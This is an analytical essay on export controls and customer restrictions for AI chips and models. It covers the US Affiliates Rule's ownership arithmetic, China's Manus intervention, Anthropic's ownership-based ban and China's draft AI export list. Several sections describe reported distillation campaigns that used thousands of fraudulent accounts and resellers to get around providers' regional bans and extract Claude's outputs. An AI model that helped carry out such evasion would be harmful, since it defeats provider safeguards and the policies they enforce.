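The argument usually starts with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give the same agencies technical help.

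The strongest form of the argument applies even to Chinese companies with no hostile intent. Suppose a Shanghai start-up that reads medical scans rents a thousand chips in Johor, and its founders are sincere. A Chinese security agency could still order them to lend it the chips for a month or hand over a model, and they could not lawfully tell the operator. Checking the start-up's record would not prevent this, because the order may come after the contract is signed. The founders could not count on a court to overrule the agency, and officials have little need of a statute to force compliance when they control a company's permits and can arrest its managers. On this view, a Chinese head office matters because it exposes the company to such orders, whatever its current business.

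In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators a declaration by two lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, who argued that these laws do not let the state order a manufacturer to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that legal limits mean little if nobody can enforce them against the security services. Clarke's point seems right, but it concerns only what the state could do.

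Chinese companies differ widely in how likely they are to be ordered to help the military. A state-owned arms maker routinely does military work, while a shopping app does none, and the army has little reason to borrow the app's rented chips when state-owned suppliers are available. A company known to have obeyed a secret order would also lose foreign customers, which gives Beijing some reason to leave successful exporters alone. If the state can compel every Chinese company, the location of a company's head office does not show which few it would use.

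American policy does not consistently follow the compulsion argument either. The Entity List names particular Chinese organisations for what they have done or might do, and officials now consider H200 sales to buyers inside China, whom Beijing can compel most easily.

As in the example of 1,000 customers, the strength of the argument for a headquarters test depends on how rare the dangerous cases are and how much harm each would do. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many companies would receive such an order, and the secrecy requirement makes the number hard to estimate from past cases.

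### Why BIS adopted a 50 percent rule

A simpler weakness of the Entity List is that a listed company can set up another company. Until September 2025, BIS restricted a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. For example, BIS listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023, but did not list the subsidiary that makes its AI servers until March 2025.

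BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could create new foreign companies to deceive exporters, and that officials were spending much effort adding these to the list one at a time. It responded with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. It did the same for companies owned by organisations on the Military End-User List, which names foreign military buyers, or by people and companies under certain Treasury sanctions.

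BIS took the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury, which had long used it for sanctions, so that exporters could reuse the checks they already made. BIS did not base the threshold on any measurement of risk, and asked the public whether to lower it. The threshold has some logic, since an owner with more than half the votes can usually choose the managers and tell them where to send a shipment.

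### How the percentages add up

Suppose two companies on the Entity List own 30 percent and 25 percent of a Malaysian electronics firm. Neither has a majority, but together they own 55 percent, so the Malaysian firm is restricted. This is true even if the two owners have no connection to each other.

Suppose a listed company A owns 50 percent of company B, and B owns 50 percent of company C. C is restricted, even though A's share of its profits is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. The Treasury applies the rule to one company at a time, starting at the top of the chain. A's half makes B restricted, and B then counts in full as a restricted owner, so its half makes C restricted too. In a chain of five such holdings, A would receive about 3 percent of the last company's profits, and that company would still need a licence for everything the rule covers.

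If A owns 49 percent of B instead, B is not restricted, and the same method can miss a company that A mostly owns. In an example from Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), B owns 60 percent of C and A owns the other 40 percent directly. A's total share of C is 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.4, or about 69 percent. But B's stake doesn't count because A owns less than half of B, so only A's direct 40 percent counts and C is not restricted. This is the Treasury's reading, and Davis Polk expects BIS to follow it.

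| Who owns the buyer | Listed owners' share of profits | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed companies, with 30% and 25% | 55% | Yes |
| B (50%), which listed company A half owns | 25% | Yes |
| Listed company A, with 49% | 49% | No, but a red flag |
| Listed company A (40%) and B (60%), of which A owns 49% | 69% | No, on the Treasury's reading |

A seller still has duties when listed companies own just under 50 percent of a buyer. BIS treats a significant minority stake, or other close ties such as shared board members, as a red flag, and the seller must then look more closely at whether the goods might reach the listed owner. If the seller knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer but not how much, it must find out, apply for a licence or find an exception that applies. Liability is strict, so a seller that ships to a restricted company has broken the law even if it honestly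 believed the listed owners held only 49 percent.

Stakes held by owners on different lists also add up, and the company they own then faces the harshest restrictions that apply to any of them. Cleary Trade Watch gives the example of a firm that is 45 percent owned by a listed military buyer and 10 percent by an Entity List company, which falls entirely under the restrictions of the 10 percent owner. A small listed shareholder could therefore be a burden, and an unlisted business might reasonably buy it out to get below the ownership threshold.

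According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, the rule did not cover companies that listed parties controlled but owned less than half of. This matters in China, where many internet companies raise foreign money through an offshore company that controls the Chinese business by contract, without owning its shares. A listed party that controlled a buyer through the same kind of contract would own 0 percent of it, so the contract would not bring the buyer under the rule.

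Kharon, which sells ownership-screening data, points out that the restrictions also pass only from a listed company to its subsidiaries. An unlisted parent can therefore avoid them by owning a new subsidiary directly instead of through the listed one. Even Inspur's server maker would have escaped the automatic test, because Inspur Group held only about a third of its shares.

### China's answer and two suspensions

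On 9 October 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China's Commerce Ministry announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment. China dominates their processing. Some of the controls applied to foreign goods containing very small amounts of Chinese material. The ministry also adopted the American 50 percent ownership threshold, saying it would in principle refuse exports to companies on its control list and to subsidiaries in which those companies held 50 percent or more.

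President Trump threatened additional tariffs of 100 percent, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. Under the two governments' agreement, China suspended the October controls for a year, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. The rule had been in force for six weeks. Under BIS's notice in the Federal Register, it would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

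The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the suspension's end date to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. The government published it on the day the suspension was due to end. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as part of the truce, and the timing of China's own steps supports that reading.

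Also on 9 November, China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, citing the eighth round of trade talks (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports a matching two-month extension for 11 organisations on a separate Chinese blacklist and dates the talks to 20 to 23 September. Neither announcement mentions rare earths.

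The suspension of the Affiliates Rule affects the fastest AI chips less than other goods, because a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence for those chips anyway under the headquarters test. The suspension matters for chipmaking parts, ordinary servers and software, and for companies on the Entity List that are not Chinese. Commerce added Megaspeed to the list during the suspension. If Megaspeed had a wholly owned subsidiary in Japan, that subsidiary could buy AI chips without a licence unless Commerce listed it by name or the seller knew the chips were going on to a restricted buyer.

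BIS estimated in its 2025 notice that suspending the rule for a year would result in 245 fewer licence applications. That is few for a rule that covered every majority-owned foreign subsidiary of every listed company. BIS may have expected most sellers to drop such customers instead of applying, in which case the number of applications is a poor measure of how much trade the rule would stop.

The episode also shows that an ownership rule, unlike Schauer's "no dogs" sign, can provoke retaliation. A list of names offends one company at a time, but an ownership rule can restrict thousands at once without any official looking at them, and China had the means to retaliate on the same scale.

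### Manus and the question of whose company it was

Manus is an AI agent, a program that can do tasks such as researching a market or building an app, with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025 and soon afterwards raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark Capital, a Silicon Valley investment firm.

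American officials looked at the company first. That January, the Treasury had begun enforcing rules on American investment in Chinese AI. They treat a company as Chinese if its headquarters, main place of business or place of incorporation is in China, or if Chinese citizens and companies own at least half of it. In May the Treasury asked Benchmark whether the rules covered its investment, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Benchmark's lawyers had advised that they did not. Manus built its product on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others instead of training its own. Its parent was a Cayman Islands company with staff in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China. The Treasury does not appear to have announced a decision.

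That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. In December 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

China's Commerce Ministry said in January 2026 that it would investigate Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. In March officials called Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered everyone involved to withdraw from it. Its one-line announcement gave no reasons (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). Meta said the deal complied with the law.

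Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, argues in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that Chinese regulators look past the holding company's address to where a business got its technology, people and data. Chinese law also defines control more broadly than a 50 percent rule would. A foreign investor with a smaller stake has control if its votes can materially influence the board, or if it can otherwise influence the company's staffing, finances or technology. The authorities published no reasons, so Zhou's explanation is an informed guess, but it fits the outcome.

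The facts about Manus just after the sale pointed to different countries:

| Fact | Answer | Country it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Head office | Singapore, since summer 2025 | Singapore |
| Most employees | Singapore, according to Meta | Singapore |
| Owner | Meta | United States |
| Founders | Chinese entrepreneurs | China |
| Where engineers developed the technology | Largely in China, according to Zhou | China |

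An American rule based on headquarters and ultimate parent would have classed Manus as an American company, but the Chinese government still reversed the sale. The presence of two founders in China probably gave the government more leverage than any registered address could.

Meta began to separate the businesses in June. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August Manus told users that it would become independent again and would delete some of the data they had generated since 29 December, when Meta acquired it. Tencent and two Chinese venture capital firms that had previously backed Manus agreed to buy Meta's shares for roughly what Meta had paid. Tencent would become the largest shareholder, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by ifeng's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东*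 (2026).

In October Manus completed a funding round of more than $500 million, led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, adds that the company had reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which would open the way to a share listing in Hong Kong.

The case supports the compulsion argument in one respect, because moving the company's headquarters did not put it out of Beijing's reach. It also weakens the argument for using headquarters as the test. If Beijing can direct a company that has moved to Singapore, a rule based on Chinese headquarters will miss companies that are dangerous under the compulsion argument. Meta, which is based in California, also gave up the purchase. It earns about a tenth of its revenue from advertisers in China, which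 may have discouraged it from defying the order. A government can put pressure on any company that has something to lose in its territory.

The order against Manus was public and stopped a sale. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would secretly order a start-up to spy or do military work, the main concern behind American rules.

Whether the Affiliates Rule restricts a company depends on which lists the rule covers. Tencent, which owns a stake in Manus, is on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, but the rule does not cover that list. Its 50 percent test would therefore not restrict Manus even if Tencent bought the whole company. The headquarters test would, because Manus would then have a Chinese ultimate parent.

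### How cheaply owners can change

Moving a whole company is expensive, and Manus gave up its Chinese offices and much of its Chinese staff to do it. Creating a new company costs very little. The Singapore government charges about 315 Singapore dollars to register one.

A listed owner can take an existing company outside the rule by selling enough of it to fall below the ownership threshold. The owner of a wholly owned subsidiary would have to sell more than half of it, and would lose more than half the profits unless the buyer was secretly acting on its behalf. The owner of exactly half of a joint venture can escape by selling a single share. Strategic classification predicts that joint ventures would escape the rule first, because their owners have to sell the least.

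A genuine sale may also change little about the business. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand in November 2020 to a group of dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Honor kept much of its staff and could soon buy American chips again. People who saw Huawei's ownership as the danger could call the sale a success for the Entity List, because Huawei lost a large business, but those worried about the Chinese state could object that a Chinese city government now owned part of Honor.

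### What a seller can find out

A seller who wants to apply a 50 percent rule has to know who owns the buyer, who owns those owners, and so on up the chain. Some governments keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Governments created these mostly to fight money laundering and tax evasion, and the registers are poorly suited to export rules.

Anyone can search Britain's register for free, but it generally records only people and companies with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or some other form of control. If three listed companies each owned 20 percent of a British firm, their combined 60 percent would be enough to restrict it, but the register might show none of them. Britain also publishes lists of ordinary shareholders, which would reveal the three if they held the shares in their own names.

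Public access to ownership records is narrower elsewhere. Singapore sells records of a private company's direct shareholders but lets only the authorities see its register of controllers. The Cayman Islands do not publish the shareholders of ordinary private companies. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down, on privacy grounds, a requirement to open registers of beneficial owners to the general public. In 2025 the United States exempted its own companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the Treasury, so a foreign seller also has difficulty finding out who ultimately owns an American company.

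A register is also only as accurate as what companies report. An employee or relative who holds shares for someone else under a private agreement appears as the owner, and the register does not show the agreement. An honest seller would have to ask the customer. According to JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025), compliance is impossible without ownership information from the customer. The seller then relies on the customer's word, as it does for end use, though shareholder records and audited accounts give it more to check the answer against.

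Commercial databases help exporters trace ownership that is openly disclosed, such as a subsidiary listed in its parent's annual report. No such tool has complete ownership data, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), which asked whether BIS would punish exporters whose screening software had missed an owner. If it would, a cautious seller has reason to refuse any customer whose ownership it cannot trace, including a harmless family firm with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. BIS offered some relief, because officials reviewing a licence application could determine that the buyer was below the 50 percent ownership threshold.

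Ownership checks work best against large companies that publish accounts and want to stay in business under their own names. A company on a restricted list could pass most of the checks a seller can make if it were willing to use a nominee or control a buyer by contract. AI developers that restrict customers by ownership depend on the same records.

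## AI models withheld by customer nationality

The developers of the leading American AI models mostly keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Customers use a website or app, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Every request passes through machines run by the developer or a cloud partner, so the developer can turn a customer away at any time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all refuse customers in mainland China and several other places, and Anthropic also refuses foreign companies with Chinese owners.

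The limits that people call nationality rules mostly depend on where a customer is and, if it is a company, who owns it. A Chinese citizen living in Toronto may use Claude, Anthropic's model, but a Canadian living in Shanghai may not. An older American export rule, on "deemed exports", does depend on citizenship, and officials argued for years about what makes a person foreign.

### Lists of supported countries

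Each company publishes a list of the countries where it offers its service. A country may be missing because of a law, even if the developer does not consider it dangerous. American sanctions prohibit most business with Iran and North Korea, and China requires companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator. Privacy law has also kept models out of friendly countries. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the privacy regulator objected, and Google postponed the launch of its chatbot in the EU that summer.

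China was never on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many Chinese developers used its API anyway until July 2024, when the company began blocking their traffic. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) offered them discounts to switch to Chinese models. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to business customers in China through its Azure cloud. Under Google's terms, developers may use the Gemini API, or offer it to others, only in listed countries.

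No single fact reliably shows where a customer is, so companies combine several. Each of them also turns away some harmless people.

| What the company checks | What it indicates | A harmless person it may turn away |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly where the connection comes from | A German engineer on a business trip to Shenzhen |
| Billing address and payment card | The country of the customer's bank | An immigrant who still banks at home |
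| Phone number | The country that issued the number | A student abroad who kept an old number |
| Identity document | Who a person is, and which state vouches for it | A refugee whose only passport is from a barred country |
| Ownership | Whose orders a company may have to follow | A Singaporean start-up with a passive Chinese majority investor |

Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations that want some of its most advanced models through the API to verify themselves with an official identity document from a supported country. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Identity documents are harder to fake than billing addresses, and the limit makes it harder to open thousands of accounts. But the check doesn't identify the person's employer, so someone with a valid French identity card could pass it while working for anyone.

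### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its sales restrictions to cover customers' ownership as well as their location. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from barred countries had kept using Claude, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new terms exclude any organisation controlled through ownership from a country where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

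Anthropic's first reason was the argument from legal compulsion. It added that subsidiaries could use Claude to develop products that end up serving hostile armies and intelligence services, and could distill it to improve their own models and compete with American and allied companies.

These worries apply to very different numbers of customers. Few Chinese-owned companies build anything for the army, so for military use the ownership test has the same problem as the head-office test in the example of 1,000 customers. It identifies Chinese competitors much more accurately, because a Chinese developer has Chinese owners almost by definition. The rule also protects Anthropic's business, which is a reason to assess the security arguments separately, though it doesn't make them false.

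Anthropic's percentage test resembles the Affiliates Rule, which BIS adopted later the same month, but the BIS rule starts at 50 percent ownership and Anthropic's only above it. An equal joint venture therefore falls outside Anthropic's percentage test, although the broader wording about control might still cover it. BIS also started from a list of named organisations, while Anthropic started from whole countries. Anthropic's wording refers to unsupported regions, not hostile ones, so read literally it would also exclude subsidiaries of companies from any place that Anthropic did not support for local legal reasons.

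TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the ban as the first public move by a major American AI company to formally block customers based on foreign ownership, and said it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year at the time. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the company wanted to limit Beijing's use of the technology for military and intelligence purposes, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

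For a large contract, Anthropic's sales staff can ask who owns the customer and look at its accounts, but nobody does this for a person who signs up with a payment card. The rule therefore works best on companies that buy openly and in bulk, which are also the ones most likely to obey it without checks.

### Barred customers who got in

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic said that together they had made more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating both its ban on this use and its regional limits.

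Two larger disclosures followed. In a letter of 10 June to two senators, Anthropic attributed a distillation campaign between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, according to a report carried by Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the operators had concentrated on software engineering and on reasoning for AI agents. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. The same month, OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

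| Developer | When Anthropic disclosed it | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026 | Over 23 million |

Anthropic holds the evidence for these attributions, and outsiders have only its descriptions. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The figures count only the campaigns Anthropic found, so, as with chip smuggling, they cannot show what share it missed.

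The ownership rule had been in force for more than five months when the first of these disclosures appeared, and the Alibaba campaign began two months later. So the rule did not stop organised users. It might have reduced their number or volume of use, but there is no count from before the rule to compare with.

People also dispute how wrong the conduct was. Anthropic itself calls distillation a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where the alleged offence ends and standard industry practice begins. Critics pointed out that American developers had trained on other people's writing without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. The export rules did not help Anthropic either, because they did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, as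 Osmonbekov (2026) noted in a June article in Fortune. A customer who receives answers receives no chips or weights, so Anthropic was relying on its own contract terms.

### What Anthropic could see

Unlike a chip supplier, a model provider receives every request in readable form and generates every answer, so Anthropic could describe in some detail what the three developers were doing.

DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which uses Claude as an automatic judge for training another model. They also asked it to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and to suggest safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought these last requests were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored topics. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic caught that campaign while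 it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

A single request rarely exposed its sender. Anthropic's example of a typical request is for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned findings, which a bank or retailer might also want. The request became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

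The Alibaba figures show why the provider has to look across accounts. The 25,000 accounts sent 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, an average of about 1,150 per account, or about 26 a day. A programmer who uses Claude at work can easily send more than that. A few accounts may have been much busier, but a limit on each account's volume would have made little difference unless it was strict enough to annoy many honest customers.

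Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies using network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Nationality played little part in detecting the campaigns, because Anthropic noticed the behaviour first and worked out afterwards who was responsible.

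Anthropic responded by using software to look for distillation patterns and for groups of accounts acting together. It shared technical signs with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudulent users had exploited most. Because of what MiniMax did, students and small security firms now have more to prove. Anthropic said it was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without harming ordinary customers.

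Providers also have limited knowledge of how their models are used. Some business contracts restrict how long a provider may keep requests. When customers reach a model through a cloud company, the developer may not see their requests. Amazon, for example, has said that it does not share customers' prompts with the developers whose models it sells. A provider that can read a request still cannot tell from it how the answer will be used, since the same code can schedule deliveries of furniture or ammunition.

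### Resold access

Some users who cannot or do not want to buy from a developer buy access from a reseller that already has accounts. Anthropic found one reseller managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When a provider closes one of these accounts, it stops only that account's traffic, and the reseller's customers may not notice.

The buyers include criminals as well as AI developers. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency said that the weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

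The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on resellers and how many on open models, which anyone can download. The difference matters for limits on customers because a provider can try to find and close resold accounts, but people running a downloaded model need no account, so no company can cut them off or ask where they live.

### Evidence that the barriers cost something

Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), in November but had not. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the cause. Moonshot expected the time between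 its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more only if it lost all its overseas computing power.

The sources were anonymous, and a developer that has missed a deadline has reason to blame someone else. The remote-access rule was only a week old at the time, so it cannot be the main cause of Z.ai's delay. Z.ai did bring out a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It is based on an earlier 750-billion-parameter model, and Z.ai says that changes to the design let it perform as well as models of 2 to 3 trillion.

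Moonshot switched to copying Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot described Google's and Meta's latest releases as attractive substitutes.

Such barriers probably delay a company more than they cost it money. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign had cost 5 cents, the total would have been $1.44 million. At 50 cents, which might be closer to the price of long programming tasks, it would have been $14.4 million. These prices are assumptions, but a company that can train a model with trillions of parameters could pay either sum, or double that to a reseller. However, its supply of answers can stop without warning in the middle of a training project, and it may have to start again with a different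 model that answers in a different style.

### Deemed exports

Since long before chatbots existed, American export regulations have treated the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Officials call this a deemed export. If a chip company in Boston shows a Chinese engineer on its staff how to make a controlled kind of chip, it needs the same permission as if it had sent the instructions to China. The rule applies whether the engineer reads a document, inspects equipment in a way that reveals how it works, or hears it explained in a meeting.

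The rule does not apply to published information, to most basic research that universities intend to publish, or to American citizens, permanent residents and refugees. For everyone else, BIS uses the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer born in Iran who has become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general objected that someone from a country of concern could take citizenship in a friendlier one and then see technology without a licence, even if the old ties remained. The inspector general recommended that BIS use the country of birth. BIS sought public comment on the idea in 2005 and received more than 300 responses, mostly hostile ones from universities and companies. It dropped the proposal in May 2006.

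| Test | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Nobody can change it, and passports usually state it | It ignores everything a person has done since |
| Current citizenship | It shows which state a person has formally joined | A person can acquire a new one and keep old loyalties |
| Permanent residence | It shows where a person has settled | Immigration queues partly decide who gets it |

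In the terms that Hardt and colleagues used, birthplace cannot be gamed, because nobody can change it. But that does not make it a good sign of risk, because a birthplace test would treat a trained agent of the Iranian government the same as a woman whose parents took her out of Tehran when she was two.

Permanent residence has a less obvious flaw. American law caps the share of employment-based green cards that can go to people born in any one country, so Indian and Chinese engineers can wait many years longer than a Norwegian with the same job. The rule can therefore still treat a Chinese engineer as a foreign person long after it stops treating a Norwegian colleague who arrived on the same day as one, although the only difference in their records may be how long they had to wait.

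The State Department, which controls military technology, uses a stricter test than BIS. It treats releasing technology to a person as an export to every country where that person is or has ever been a citizen, or is a permanent resident. An Iranian-born Canadian counts as Canadian for a commercial laser, but as both Canadian and Iranian for a missile part. Canadian workers born in restricted countries brought human-rights complaints after employers kept them off American defence contracts.

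Official reviews found the licensing system easy to pass and hard to enforce. The General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that Commerce had approved 822 applications for deemed exports in fiscal 2001 and rejected 3. Commerce attached security conditions to almost all the licences but did not regularly visit employers to check compliance. Either nearly all the applicants were harmless or officials could not identify those who were not. Some employers may also have decided not to hire people they expected to have trouble licensing, and the figures would not show this.

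A committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, reviewed the system for the Commerce Department in 2007 and concluded that it no longer served its purpose. The committee recommended controlling fewer technologies and judging a person's ties by birthplace, earlier countries of residence, present citizenship and past conduct taken together. Officials would then use judgement, as Schauer's sensible doorkeeper does, but they would have to know a great deal about each engineer. BIS kept the simple test and wrote it into the regulations in 2016.

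BIS has also recognised that the rule could harm AI companies. When it widened the chip controls in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports from its main licence requirement for the technology behind AI chips. American chip designers employ many engineers who are citizens of the controlled countries. A strict rule against Chinese nationals would also have hurt the AI laboratories it was meant to protect. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, estimated that in 2022 people with first degrees from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with American first degrees.

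Suspicion can drive people away even without a formal ban. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2023 survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. The survey followed years of federal investigations into scientists' links with China, so the result reflects more than export rules, and people who felt strongly may have been more likely to respond. Company statements can have a similar effect. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had studied in Beijing, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and attributed about 40% of the decision to Anthropic's public statements about China. The September announcement had described China as an adversarial nation, though nothing in the new terms applied to Anthropic's own staff.

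### China's draft list of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, along with 17 in solar power and biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Under the draft, the need for a licence would depend on how a company delivers a model and hardly at all on who the customer is. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use the same model through a website, an app, an API or other online software, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

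A Chinese magazine article by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the tests. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, the most sensitive class, and of high-performance agents made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict a model's core technology if any one of three things is true:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
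- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

For agents, the triggers include the ability to break a job into a chain of 20 or more steps at stated levels of accuracy, and support for 60 or more agents working together.

ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, illustrates how this differs from Anthropic's rule. The model has more than 2 trillion parameters, and Baidu has not released its weights. A bank in Jakarta could use it over the internet without any Chinese licence, but Baidu would need permission to install a copy in the bank's own data centre. The distinction makes sense as a way to keep control, because Baidu can read requests sent to its own servers and cut the customer off, but it can do neither once a copy runs in Jakarta.

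The draft's new controls would not apply to distillation, so a foreign developer could collect millions of answers from ERNIE 5.0 through the API to train its own model. This may matter little to Beijing while the strongest models to copy are American. Chinese authorities had discussed tighter limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a July report that AsiaOne cites, but the October proposal did not include those limits.

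The exemption for technology that is already public would cover the downloadable versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, even though both models have more than 2 trillion parameters. It would also cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion and would otherwise meet the test for the top ten. A Chinese company could need a licence to install its model for a single known customer abroad, while anyone, including people the Chinese government would not approve, could download a rival's equally capable model. New open releases would go through simplified licensing, so publishing a model worldwide could be easier than selling one copy.

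The proposal also covers transfers of ownership, foreign licences to use intellectual property, and changes of control involving foreigners. 荣 connects these provisions to the sale of Manus to Meta. Public consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

### Whether refusing customers by country is worth the harm

Withholding models by nationality mostly harms people with no connection to the suspected companies. American laboratories have publicly accused at least five Chinese developers of distillation, but China has 1.4 billion people. Hospitals, translators and students there lose the same service as the Qwen laboratory. A student's nearest substitute is a Chinese model, and when OpenAI blocked Chinese developers in 2024, its competitors gained customers. Some harmless users presumably also buy access from resellers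 who serve distillers and criminals.

A provider could instead ban accused companies by name and sell to everyone else. It would have more paying customers and would probably know more about them, because honest Chinese companies would sign up under their own names. However, a banned company can buy through a new one, as BIS found with the Entity List, and front companies would be much harder to spot among ordinary Chinese business customers.

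The better argument for a country rule is that it makes some detection easier. A barred company that still wants access has to use false accounts, shared payment methods and coordinated traffic, and a provider can look for these without knowing what the answers are for. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, were identified partly by their shared payment methods and identical timing. The rule also lets a provider close a barred company's account without proving that the company used the answers for distillation.

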